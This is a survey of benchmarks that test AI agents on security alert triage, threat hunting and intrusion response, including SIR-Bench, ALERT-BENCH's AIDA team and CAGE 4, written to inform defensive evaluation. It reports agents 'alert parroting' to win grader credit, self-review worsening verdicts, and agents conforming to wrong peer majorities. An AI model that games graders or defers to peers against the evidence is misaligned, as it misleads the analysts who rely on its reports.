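*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built at Amazon Web Services. The team replayed 129 incident patterns from the company's response records in dedicated cloud accounts. For each pattern, software set up the servers, storage and permissions, then carried out the attacker's steps from a separate account, which left genuine logs. A language model wrote variants with different names, regions, times and techniques, and engineers rejected about 15% of them. Of the 794 cases in the final set, 475 were real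 attacks and 319 were harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as an administrator's routine work.

An agent can sometimes reach the right conclusion by repeating the alert it was given. For example, if most alerts about stolen credentials in a test are real, an agent can correctly report a theft without running a single query. Begimher and colleagues call this alert parroting. A language model that grades the agent's report may accept it, because such graders tend to treat a repeated alert as confirmation.

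The researchers therefore instruct the grader to assume that no attack took place unless there is concrete evidence beyond the alert. For the stolen credentials, this could be log entries showing that someone used them to enter a second account, read particular storage folders and send data to an outside address. An agent that only rewords the alert gets no credit for investigating.

Engineers also listed the findings that a good investigation of each case should reach, and marked those that the agent could not have copied from the alert. A program checks whether the report contains a listed finding by measuring how many words the two share in the same order. It agreed with human judges 91.3% of the time, but it doesn't account for meaning. If the expected finding were "attacker created a new administrator account", a report containing "attacker did not create a new administrator account"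 would score about 0.71 by the usual formula, well above the 0.42 needed for a match.

Begimher and colleagues tested only their own agent and don't name the model behind it. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases. Over ten runs, the scores typically varied by one to three percentage points. The researchers say experienced analysts recognise 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms, but those figures come from the records of working security centres, not from analysts who tried the same cases.

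If one alert in a hundred were a real attack, only about 3.6% of this agent's escalations would be real attacks. If it handled 4,500 alerts a day, it would send analysts about 1,200 false alarms each day. Alerts in a real queue may be easier to judge, because the researchers chose harmless cases that look like attacks.

According to the summary, the agent found 41.9% of the expected findings that went beyond the alert, but the figures for the four types of attack average only about 34%. The summary also reports more cases with at least five such findings (68.4%) than with at least three (64.6%), which is impossible. Its figure for dismissed false alarms doesn't match the figures for the separate types either, which average about 69%. The 97.1% figure does match its breakdown.

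The agent scored worst on malicious files that run on a server, where it dismissed fewer than half of the false alarms and found 18% of the expected evidence. It could read only the log of calls to the cloud service, which doesn't record what programs do inside a machine.

### Searching without a starting point

Threat hunting is the search for an intrusion that nobody has noticed yet. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests agents on this task. Its software combines 105 recorded attack procedures into 26 simulated campaigns. For each campaign, the agent must write queries to find the malicious records in a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. It receives no alert or questions, although Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* mentions a threat briefing.

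In this test, an agent flags an event it thinks is malicious by submitting the event's exact time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, correctly flagging 3.8% of the malicious events on average. This figure is recall, so it doesn't measure how many of the model's flags were wrong. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did worse, and no model flagged every malicious event in any run.

To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events in every tactic, which Chona and colleagues consider the minimum for an agent that works without supervision. A tactic is one of the attacker's aims, such as stealing credentials or moving to another machine. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models did not reach it for any.

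The list of malicious events was derived from published detection rules. A SIEM with the same rules would presumably raise alerts for many of those events, so the low scores matter most for attacks an organisation has no rules for.

Kumar runs Simbian, which sells AI agents for security work. He said Simbian reaches 95% accuracy with customers by adding other software and information to the model (Williams, 2026, *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*). The company has an interest in showing that a model alone is not enough, and the report doesn't describe how Simbian measured the 95%.

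Simbian tested 11 models for that announcement, and Claude Opus 4.6 again came first. The models included the newer Claude Opus 4.7, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*. Opus 4.6 found three times as many flags as Gemini 3 Flash, at about 100 times the cost.

### Why the scores differ so much

The tests differ in how much they give the agent, how much it has to search, and what they count as success.

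| Test | Starting point | Material to search | What counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIABench | A question | Files from one incident | Each answer | 82%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Boss of the SOC | A question, usually with earlier answers | Logs of two attacks | Points, less the cost of hints | 94%, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | An alert and a question | 57 log tables | Answers, and steps towards them | 0.606 of 1, Claude Opus 4.5 |
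| SIR-Bench | An alert | Logs of a cloud account | The verdict on the alert | 97% of attacks, model unnamed |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | No alert | 75,000 to 135,000 records | Each malicious event | 3.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 |

Even a neutrally worded question gives the agent a strong hint. If asked whether there was a port scan, the agent knows which pattern to look for and which it can ignore. The answers to earlier questions help more, and in the runs without logs they raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 50% to 75% of the points. A hunting agent has to think of every question itself. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606 starting from an alert, and its successor, Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of events without one.

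Those two results come from different data and scoring, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to the hint. Simbian could measure this by comparing how much the hunting agent finds with and without being given one malicious event at the start of each campaign.

The amount of material an agent has to read also affects its accuracy. Without a step that summarised long tool outputs, GPT-4o ran out of context in 11 of the 25 SIABench incidents. GPT-5 can read more at once and never ran out, but summaries still raised its score on network traffic from 82% to 88%, and on memory copies from 65% to 76%. Large amounts of irrelevant text seem to make an agent less accurate even when they fit in its context. A real network produces far more data than any of these tests contain.

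Partial credit can raise an agent's score above the share of questions it answered correctly. In ExCyTIn-Bench, a correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer can still earn 0.4 if it includes the last step before the answer, and each earlier step is worth 0.4 times the one after it. An agent that found the last two steps but missed the answer would get 0.56 (0.4 + 0.16). Claude could therefore have scored 0.606 by answering half of the questions correctly and averaging 0.21 on the rest.

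CyberSOCEval's multiple-choice questions can have several right options, and a model gets credit only if it chooses exactly the right set. A question with seven options has 127 possible answers, so guessing succeeds less than 1% of the time on the malware questions. A score of 25% is therefore far better than chance.

In the hunting test, Williams reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 46% of the attack evidence per tactic, just short of the 50% pass mark, while the paper reports that it found 3.8% of the events. Averaging over tactics could explain the difference. Suppose a campaign uses 11 tactics, and the agent finds all ten events left by five of them but none of the 250 left by the other six. It has found 3.8% of the events, but its average over the tactics is 45%. One event may be enough for a team that only needs to know an intruder is present, but a team that has to remove the intruder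 from every machine needs most of them.

The age of the models also makes these results harder to interpret. Among these tests, only Boss of the SOC has scores for models from mid-2026, and those scores are the most affected by memorised answers. In June 2026, *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) still used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SecRespond* (2026) includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but covers the response after a break-in. Current models would probably do better on most of the older tests, but how much better they would be at hunting is unknown because nobody has repeated that test with them.

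### What the tests leave out

The harmless cases in SIR-Bench all contain clear evidence that the activity was legitimate, so a thorough agent can always resolve them. In practice, the evidence may not be in any log, as with the unannounced payroll backup. As SentinelLABS points out, analysts also use tickets, internal wikis, emails and chats, and the benchmarks include almost none of these. A good score on logs with clear evidence therefore shows little about how an agent would handle harmless activity that sets off an alert in practice.

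Jajodia and colleagues assume that all the evidence is intact and available, but some logs may never have been collected. An agent that finds nothing in the remaining logs may then conclude that nothing happened. A researcher could easily test this by deleting one table from a benchmark and checking whether the agent reports the gap or declares the account harmless.

The attackers in these tests exist only as recordings, so they can't react. A real attacker who notices the investigation might switch to another stolen account, delete logs or start copying data sooner. Agents that search slowly and thoroughly therefore look better in a benchmark than they would against a live intruder. According to SentinelLABS, the four benchmarks it reviewed, including ExCyTIn-Bench and CyberSOCEval, don't measure the time to detect or contain an attack.

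Most of the scoring also rewards guessing. In SIABench, a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, so an agent loses nothing by guessing. In a security centre, a wrong answer can lead staff to close a case prematurely. If each wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gains, GPT-5's score would fall from 81% to about 66% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 82% to about 70%. The gap would grow from one point to four, giving a team that fears false reassurance a clearer reason to choose Claude.

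Comparisons with people are also weak. Jajodia and colleagues wanted to know whether models match a junior analyst, and they asked 14 security professionals and researchers to review their method of rewriting questions. But they report no analyst's score on the questions, so SIABench doesn't show whether a junior analyst would score above or below 82%.

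## Whether several agents correct one another's mistakes

An agent's wrong verdict does little harm if another agent catches it before the alert leaves the queue. Designers of agent teams rely on this, and some also expect a single agent to find its own mistakes if it is prompted to look again. Tsegai and colleagues tested both ideas on security alerts in October 2026. They measured how well one agent triaged alerts using different reasoning methods, traced its mistakes, and designed their AIDA team to prevent them.

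### Five methods for a single agent

The ALERT-BENCH benchmark replays four days of recorded logs from an attacked network through a working SIEM. An agent gets one alert and must search for any other evidence. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. Nearly all of the other 1,022 were successful email logins, general notices from an intrusion detector, or records of encrypted connections.

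Every agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and used the same search tools.

| Method | What the agent does | Most searches allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Makes a few searches, then decides | 3 |
| ReAct | Reads each result before choosing the next search | 5 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 |
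| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then answers its own checking questions and revises | 10 |

The single pass did best, but it still missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Judging by its F1 score of 0.744, it raised only about one false alarm. The majority vote missed 54% of the attack alerts and used more than five times as many tokens as the single pass. Chain-of-Verification used the most tokens and did worst, missing 70%, with an F1 of 0.371.

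The methods often missed different alerts, and 199 of the 225 that needed escalation were escalated by at least one method. But a team that escalated every alert flagged by any method would also have escalated 143 harmless ones. Its F1 would have been about 0.70, lower than the single pass, so a team needs to be able to tell which member is right to gain from disagreement.

### Why the agents missed attacks

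Agents often treated an empty search as a sign of safety. But an agent that looks up the payroll account's network address in the wrong hour may find nothing even if the account has been compromised. In the tests, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five methods, 1,148 investigations ended in a dismissal without the agent finding any records. In 211 of them (18%), the alert came from the attack. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the whole set, so dismissing an alert after an empty investigation was no safer than dismissing one at random.

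More searching probably didn't help because ReAct ran into empty results more often than the single pass. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. When both found records for the same attack alert, they did about equally well.

Self-review made more verdicts wrong than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, making 79 correct ones wrong and correcting 16. Chain-of-Verification made 132 correct verdicts wrong and corrected 25. Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65, while the number of attack alerts Chain-of-Verification caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had found no new record, so it was only reinterpreting what it had already read.

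Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reported the same weakness in general reasoning. Without outside feedback, models struggled to correct their answers and sometimes made them worse. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) is more favourable, describing models that recovered from errors researchers had planted in their reasoning. But a planted error in mathematics may be easier for a model to notice than its own misreading of an ambiguous log, so this result doesn't show that self-review would work on alerts.

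The agents also did not search harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although a dismissal is usually final and an escalation gets a second look. The number of searches differed by at most 25% between the two. Four of the five methods found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

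### How AIDA checks a verdict

AIDA's three agents work from the append-only ledger described earlier. The Strategist decides what to look for, and the Executor, the program that queries the SIEM, runs each search. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it.

The Adversary then looks for faults in the verdict. It receives the evidence, the verdict and the Strategist's confidence in it, but not the reasoning behind it. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict, or that a specific missing fact could change the verdict. The Judge weighs both sides and either decides or orders another round of searching, up to three rounds in all.

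In one case, an employee's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist called this an attack, with a confidence of 0.95, because a person was unlikely to log in so often. The Adversary answered that the ledger held no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge dismissed the alert, and the logins were in fact harmless.

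The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can dismiss one if it has evidence that explains the activity as harmless, or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing the alert, but a search that finds nothing is not sufficient.

On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.958. It caught 23 of the 26 attack alerts that all five methods had missed. It ran 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert, compared with 2.3 before escalating one. But it sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five methods.

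### How much the extra agents add

These results don't show that the agents corrected one another, because the Strategist might have done well alone. Tsegai and colleagues checked this by removing agents and testing the system on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack.

| Agents | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
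| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

On its own, the Strategist missed as many attack alerts as the whole team. It works much like ReAct, in a loop of up to five searches, yet its F1 was 0.917, while ReAct's on the full set was at most 0.625. Most of that gap is probably due to the Strategist's instructions, which include the rules that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm and that an empty search doesn't show an alert to be harmless. The Strategist also gets tidier search results from the Executor. A better-instructed single agent therefore gave most of the reduction in missed attacks, using a third more tokens than the single pass.

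The full test gave a similar result. The Judge overturned the Strategist on 31 of 1,247 alerts and was right every time. In all 31 cases, the Strategist had chosen to escalate a harmless alert. The other agents therefore cut false alarms from 43 to 12 but recovered none of the attack alerts that the Strategist had dismissed.

Without the Judge, the Adversary made the final decision, and false alarms rose from one to nine, more than the Strategist raised alone. An agent whose task is to find fault seems to be a poor choice for that role. The full team's F1 score was 0.952, against 0.895 without the Judge, a difference that chance would not easily produce. Chance could easily produce the F1 differences between the full team and the other two versions, so the Adversary's own contribution remains unproven.

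The Judge may also contribute less than it appears to. In the full test, the Adversary rated the strength of its challenge at 0.8 or higher in all 31 cases that the Judge overturned, and at 0.2 or lower in all 1,216 others. A line of code that reversed the verdict whenever the rating passed 0.5 would have produced identical results. The Judge could also order more searching, but it never did so while the team ran on GPT-4.1. With GPT-OSS 120B, further rounds corrected seven verdicts and made none wrong, but with the small Llama 3.1 8B they corrected 18 and made 33 wrong.

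### How demanding the test was

Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from somebody scanning the company's website for hidden pages or for flaws in WordPress, its publishing software. Two detection rules for requests that the web server had rejected raised all 220, and neither raised any of the harmless alerts. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have scored an F1 of 0.989, better than AIDA. Nobody could have written that script without seeing the answers, but its score shows that most of the attack alerts required little judgement. On an ordinary website, broken links and faulty software also cause rejected requests, so the agents would have to tell these apart from a scan.

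Only five attack alerts concerned anything else, and AIDA missed four of them. It missed all three alerts about a scan for network services and one of the two about an attacker gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to measure a rate. But an attacker with administrator rights matters far more than one still looking at the website, and the overall score hardly reflects that difference.

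AIDA's design also responds to the three failures that Tsegai and colleagues found in the same 1,247 alerts on which they later reported its success. They tuned the agents' prompts on 170 other alerts and finalized them before the final evaluation, so the prompts were not fitted to individual test alerts. However, those 170 came from the same attack on the same network as the test alerts. The Strategist is instructed that, for scans, the alert itself is often the only evidence, which fits this attack very well.

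A smaller test used a second recorded attack, which included uploading a malicious program to a web server, cracking passwords and stealing data. With unchanged instructions, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised 2 false alarms among 317 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.927. This is the best evidence that the design works beyond the case that inspired it. Tsegai and colleagues don't say how many of the 20 alerts came from the later stages of the attack, and they don't report how the five single-agent methods did on this recording. Both recordings belong to the same public collection, so a network with different software and detection rules would be a harder test.

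GPT-4.1 was about a year and a half old at the time of the study. Current models may handle empty searches and self-review better, which would help the single-agent methods most.

### What happens when attacks are rare

Attack alerts made up 18% of the main test set, but in a real queue they may be one in a thousand or fewer. Suppose a team receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them attack alerts, and AIDA's error rates stay the same. AIDA would catch 96.9% of the attack alerts, or 9.7, and wrongly escalate 12 of every 1,022 harmless alerts, or 117 of the 9,990. Analysts would therefore get 127 alerts, of which about 1 in 13 would be attack alerts, compared with nearly 19 in 20 in the benchmark.

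The same calculation shows what each design trades away.

| Verdict from | Alerts escalated per day | Real attacks among them | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 16 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| AIDA's Strategist, before review | 430 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| AIDA, after review | 127 | 9.7 | 0.3 |

The single pass sends analysts a short list in which more than a third of the alerts are real, but it misses four attack alerts a day. AIDA misses almost none but gives analysts eight times as many alerts to read. Which is better depends on whether other alerts would reveal the intrusions that the four missed alerts belong to, and on how carefully people read a list in which 92% of the alerts are false.

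Because attacks are rare, the Adversary and the Judge are also more useful than they look in the benchmark. Their 31 corrections barely affect the number of attacks caught, but at this scale they spare analysts about 300 false alarms a day. If cost is proportional to tokens, the extra agents add about 9 cents per alert, or $890 a day. That is roughly $3 for each false alarm avoided, which is less than ten minutes of an analyst's time would cost.

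These figures are uncertain because they rest on few errors. With twelve errors in 1,022, the true rate could produce anywhere from about 70 to 200 false alarms a day. The single pass made only about one error, so its true rate could be several times higher than the table assumes. In the second recorded attack, AIDA's false-alarm rate was about half as high, and at that rate about one escalation in eight would be real. If only one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, as at the Illinois centre, the share of escalations that were real would fall to about 1 in 120.

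### Agents that agree too easily

AIDA hides the Strategist's reasoning from the Adversary because agents that read one another's answers tend to adopt them. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested a model on reasoning questions after six other agents had all given the same wrong answer. GPT-4o gave up 24% of the answers it got right when working alone, and 38% if the other agents had been right in earlier rounds. CORTEX, the triage team that clears its memory after every alert, would at least keep agents from building up a record of being right from one case to the next.

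Newer models still conform, though less often in a somewhat different test. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, confronted 12 open-weight models with seven peers who agreed on a wrong answer. The models switched to it in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned before answering. The rate without reasoning rose to 16.7% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. Even an arbitrary division into "blue" and "green" had an effect.

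One correct dissenter greatly reduces conformity in people but did little to reduce it in these models. If the dissenter came from the majority's group, the models ignored it. If the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter came from outside, conformity rose to 21.4%. A security team that brings in another company's agent as a critic might therefore do better not to tell the other agents where it comes from. Having the models reason before answering removed most of these effects.

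Debate can also make agreement among agents weak evidence that their answer is right. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small open-weight model answer questions, read one another's answers and answer again. In a comparison condition, the same agents reconsidered their answers without seeing the others'. Debate improved on a simple vote by about one percentage point for two of the three models tested, and by an uncertain half point for the third. But all three agents settled on the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after reconsidering alone.

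Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures, three agents are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation this gives three, and with a correlation of 1 it gives one. After twelve rounds of debate, on questions where the agents had at first disagreed, the three were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters. Without communication they were still worth 1.70 to 2.10. If three agents discuss the payroll alert at length and all vote to dismiss it, an analyst should give that about as much weight as one agent's opinion.

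The same experiments support AIDA's design, which withholds the Strategist's reasoning. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, 69% of a peer's influence came from its reasoning and the rest from its answer alone. In 65% of the cases where that model changed its answer, it had settled on the new one right after reading its peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. A debate transcript may therefore not show an analyst why an agent changed its answer.

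The effect of debate varies with the models and the task. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared votes before and after debate among groups of three older models. On common-sense questions, every group did worse after debate. On a broad knowledge test, accuracy fell from 40% to 28% for one mixture of two weak models but rose from 58% to 63% for a group with three different models. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) partly explains these results. Agents that start in a correct majority almost always end up right, but weaker agents that face an incorrect majority tend to defer to it.

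### Errors in shared evidence

A mistake can also spread without any argument. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in teams of agents and counted how many came to rely on it. Depending on how the agents were connected, 82% to 100% eventually did. In the model they fitted to these results, an agent that had accepted the claim had at most a 2.5% chance per round of dropping it.

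Teams of agents make fewer errors when a coordinator checks their results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents and teams in 260 configurations on tasks such as web research, financial analysis and programming. Teams whose members worked separately, without anyone checking their results, multiplied errors in the working steps by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator that checked results. Extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. None of the tasks involved security alerts, but the pattern fits the small gain that AIDA's team made over its capable Strategist.

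A checker can't catch an error that it shares. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put factual errors into six kinds of agent team running on three Qwen models. An error in the input that all the agents received lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average. The same kind of error given to only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points, since the others could often make up for it.

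AIDA's ledger is this kind of shared input. The Adversary and the Judge can see only what the Strategist searched for. In the second recorded attack, AIDA missed the only attack alert. The Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested just once in a long scan, so the search returned nothing except the original alert, and all three agents agreed to dismiss it.

Running the Judge on a different model might not solve this, since it would read the same incomplete ledger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

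A more promising change would be to let the Adversary run its own searches before it sees the Strategist's verdict. Tsegai and colleagues could test this on the seven attack alerts that AIDA missed in the main set. Three of those would be hard for any design, because their log lines differ from harmless ones only in the time and a process number, so agents could distinguish them only by using the surrounding records.

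## Whether agents can contain an intrusion on their own

An agent that has correctly worked out what an attacker did still has to choose a response and make it work. Suppose it correctly concludes that someone has stolen the payroll account. If it disables the account, the attacker may carry on in a session that was already open or switch to another account created earlier. If it isolates the payroll server, payroll stops. Most of the benchmarks described so far score the agent's findings or its verdict, so they don't measure how well it would choose and carry out a response.

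Researchers have tested agents' responses to intrusions in two main ways. In one, the agent acts on a simulated network while the attack continues. In the other, the agent is given frozen copies of machines from real intrusions and writes a cleanup plan, but nobody carries it out.

### A simulated network to defend

Much of the research on automatic response uses CybORG, a program that simulates a computer network under attack. The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership, runs the CAGE competitions on it. CAGE 4 was the first in which a team of agents defended the network.

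The CAGE 4 network has a headquarters, two field sites and a contractor's network, where the attacker starts. Five defending agents each guard part of the overall network. A scripted attacker scans for machines, breaks in, gains administrator rights and then damages services. Scripted users work on the machines throughout, and occasionally one falls for a phishing message and lets the attacker in. An episode lasts 500 steps.

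Each defender sees events only in its own part of the network. The simulator reports each event once, and users' ordinary work sets off false alerts, so a defender has to keep its own list of suspicious machines. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, a November 2026 audit by Rice, Park and Kwasinski, checked how accurate such a list is. Against the standard attacker, the list contained 38% of the machines at a typical moment. Only 28.5% of the listed machines were compromised, and the list missed nearly half of all compromised machines.

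A defender can analyse a machine, set up a decoy, remove malicious processes, restore a machine from a clean copy, or block traffic between zones. Restoring takes five steps, removing takes three, and analysing or setting up a decoy takes two. Each defender can do only one of these at a time.

In CAGE 4, the defending team can only lose points. It loses them when users can't work or can't reach a service, and when the attacker completes a damaging action. It also loses one point each time it orders a machine restored, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the documentation. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593. A compromised machine doesn't lower the score until the attacker uses it to disrupt something, so quietly copying a database has no effect on the score. CAGE 4 therefore tests how well a team keeps services running, and is of little use for judging how well it prevents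 theft.

### Restoring a machine or keeping it in service

In this example of the trade-off, the action times and the one-point penalty for restoring are real, but the other penalties are invented. At step 1, an alert flags a server. Users lose one point of work for each step the restoration takes. If the attacker is on the server, they will disrupt it at steps 6 and 10, with a ten-point penalty each time.

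| Defender's moves | Points lost if the attacker is there | Points lost if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Restore at once (steps 1–5) | 6 | 6 |
| Analyse (steps 1–2), then restore if the attacker is there (steps 3–7) | 16 | 0 |
| Leave the server in service for ten steps | 20 | 0 |

Restoring at once is better than analysing first if the chance that the attacker is there exceeds 6/16, or 37.5%, so a defender whose list of suspects is right 28.5% of the time should analyse first. If the attacker waited until step 8 to strike, analysing first would lose 6 points in a real attack and none in a false alarm, so it would never be the worse choice. The defender can't see when a particular attacker will strike and can only learn how long attackers usually wait.

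If a second alert arrives at step 2, while the agent is still restoring the first server, the agent can't touch the second server until step 6. An agent that doesn't track whether it is busy may order the second restoration at steps 2, 3, 4 and 5. The simulator discards all four orders without an error message but still penalises the agent four points, as Rice and colleagues confirmed by running such a case.

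### Defenders trained by trial and error

Before researchers tried language models in these simulations, they mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many episodes and training makes the actions that led to better scores more likely. Two of these programs have become the standard comparisons for CAGE 4 because their code and trained models are public. KEEP represents the network as a graph of machines, files and connections. It came fifth of 14 in the competition with a score of −193.68, while the winner scored −113.81. H-MARL Expert, released after the competition, has one policy that chooses among three specialised ones, and its creators report a score of −129.53.

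Trained defenders decide very quickly, but they need a simulator and a lot of training, they can't explain their choices, and they may do badly on a different network or against a different attacker. Rice and colleagues wrote a version of the standard attacker that gains administrator rights faster and spends more of its time damaging services. Against this attacker, KEEP's loss rose from 187 points to 1,116 and H-MARL's from 136 to 843. Some of that increase would happen with any defender, because the new attacker does more damage. Rice and colleagues know of no production network that runs a response policy learned this way, although many run playbooks that isolate machines automatically.

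### Language models in the same simulation

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, put language models into CAGE 4 beside trained defenders. Their software turned each observation into text, and the model replied with an action and a reason. The prompt told the model it was a cybersecurity expert defending a network, and did not mention a simulation or a score. Each request contained only the standing instructions and the current observation, so the model had no list of earlier suspects.

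CAGE 4 lets each defender send the others eight bits per step but doesn't define what they mean. Castro and colleagues gave them these meanings:

- Bits 0 to 4 stand for the areas of the five defenders. The sender sets a bit to 1 if it has seen malicious activity coming from that area.
- Bits 5 and 6 give the worst problem in the sender's own area: 00 for none, 01 for a scan or remote exploit, 10 for an attacker with a user's rights, and 11 for one with an administrator's rights.
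- Bit 7 is 1 if the sender is busy.

For example, the message 00001111 means that the sender has seen an attack from defender 4's area, has an attacker with administrator rights in its own area, and is busy. This is enough to warn a neighbour, but not to identify a particular machine.

A team of five KEEP defenders, which Castro and colleagues trained to use these messages, scored an average of −493 against a range of attackers. A team of five GPT-4o-mini agents averaged −2,547. Each experiment had only two episodes, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Against an attacker that concentrated on critical services, the language models scored worse than having no defenders at all. Castro and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which ignores how much control the attacker has gained. The models' actions may also have disrupted service for users, for example by blocking traffic.

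The result reflects this set-up more than language models in general. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even then, and the researchers chose it because it was fast. They also told it to act as an expert, which may not have suited it. In an earlier trial with one language-model defender, GPT-4o-mini averaged −3,810 with the expert role and −2,888 with plain instructions, though with so few episodes the difference could be luck.

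Four language models were each tested in a team with four KEEP defenders, and o3-mini scored best and DeepSeek-V3 worst. A team of GPT-4o-mini agents took about 104 times as long as a trained team to run an experiment (4,705 seconds against 45). But if the 4,705 seconds cover both episodes, the agents made 5,000 decisions at roughly one second each, which is fast enough for most real intrusions.

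The language models needed no training, and an operator could change their strategy by rewriting the prompt. They also gave a reason for every action, which an analyst could check against the logs, but some of the reasons were wrong. The models sometimes misidentified which defender had sent a message or misinterpreted an action. Until the researchers defined "Remove" in the prompt, a model misinterpreted it as disconnecting the machine instead of deleting malicious processes. On a real network, that mistake could take a healthy server offline.

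The two kinds of defender also chose different actions. In one episode, o3-mini mostly set up decoys and analysed machines, and avoided restoring them. Castro and colleagues suspect it avoided this because they had warned it about disrupting users. Going by the reasons it gave, 194 of its 499 decisions were reactions to an earlier action that had failed or not yet finished. KEEP appeared much more passive and spent many steps monitoring or sleeping.

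### What a CAGE 4 score measures

The audit by Rice and colleagues weakens several comparisons, including that last one. The simulator discards any order sent to a defender that is still busy, and its log records the step as "Sleep". KEEP has no sleep action, so its logged "Sleep" steps were probably those on which it was busy restoring or removing something. Castro and colleagues also left sleeping out of the language model's options, to keep it active, so it had to give an order at every step and the simulator discarded any it gave while busy. The discarded orders probably explain little of the language models' poor score, since only orders to restore carry a one-point penalty and o3-mini avoided those.

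The penalty for restoring greatly affects the scores of trained defenders. KEEP gave about 77 restore orders per episode, and the penalties for them made up 41% of its total loss. H-MARL gave about 37. KEEP trailed H-MARL by 51 points in the audit, and 40 of those points came from the difference in restore penalties.

Both programs check whether a defender is busy before sending it an order. When Rice and colleagues switched the check off, H-MARL's score fell from −136 to −282, even though its defenders carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. Two teams that do the same things to the network can therefore differ by 146 points because one sends orders that the simulator ignores.

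Chance also affects the scores. KEEP picks its actions partly at random, and the competition's evaluation script doesn't fix the random numbers for those picks. This randomness accounted for 89% of the variation in KEEP's score between episodes. Even an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, more than the 4.65 points between first and second place in the competition. Training adds more variation. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a repaired version of its published method, and the results ranged from −317 to −190.

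They read five published sets of comparisons from 2024 to 2026, and none stated everything a reader needs to compare the scores. Two of the examples are serious:

- ACDZero, a defender that searches ahead through possible moves, reports that 71% of its recovery actions were correct, compared with 61% for KEEP, but doesn't define "correct". Rice and colleagues scored KEEP's restorations in two ways. They got 45.6% when a restoration counted as correct only if the attacker was really on the machine, and 71.6% when an earlier alert about the machine was enough.
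- HC-MARL, a defender with a hierarchy of agents, reports −131.6 against −181.6 for H-MARL. The second figure belongs to a weaker version of H-MARL, and the stronger version's −129.5 is slightly better than HC-MARL's own score. HC-MARL also uses seven defenders where the standard scenario has five.

The most important figure for containment is that only 45.6% of KEEP's restorations were of machines with an attacker on them. KEEP carried out 77 restorations per episode, so it wiped a machine with no attacker on it about 42 times. In the simulation, the penalty for each of these is one point and perhaps some lost work. A program trained with such a small penalty learns to restore freely. On a company's network, it would wipe healthy machines more often than infected ones, and it would need retraining with realistic penalties before anyone could trust it to restore machines.

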